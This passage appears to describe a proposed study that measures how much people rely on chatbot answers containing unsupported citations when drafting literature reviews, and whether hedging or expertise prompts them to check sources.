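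Researchers could measure reliance more directly with a writing task. Each participant would use chatbot answers to draft two short literature reviews, one in their own field and one outside it. Some claims in the answers would have relevant citations that do not support them, and half of those claims would also be hedged. Researchers would count the unsupported claims that reach the drafts to see how much expertise and hedging help, and record which sources participants open to see whether hedges lead them to check.
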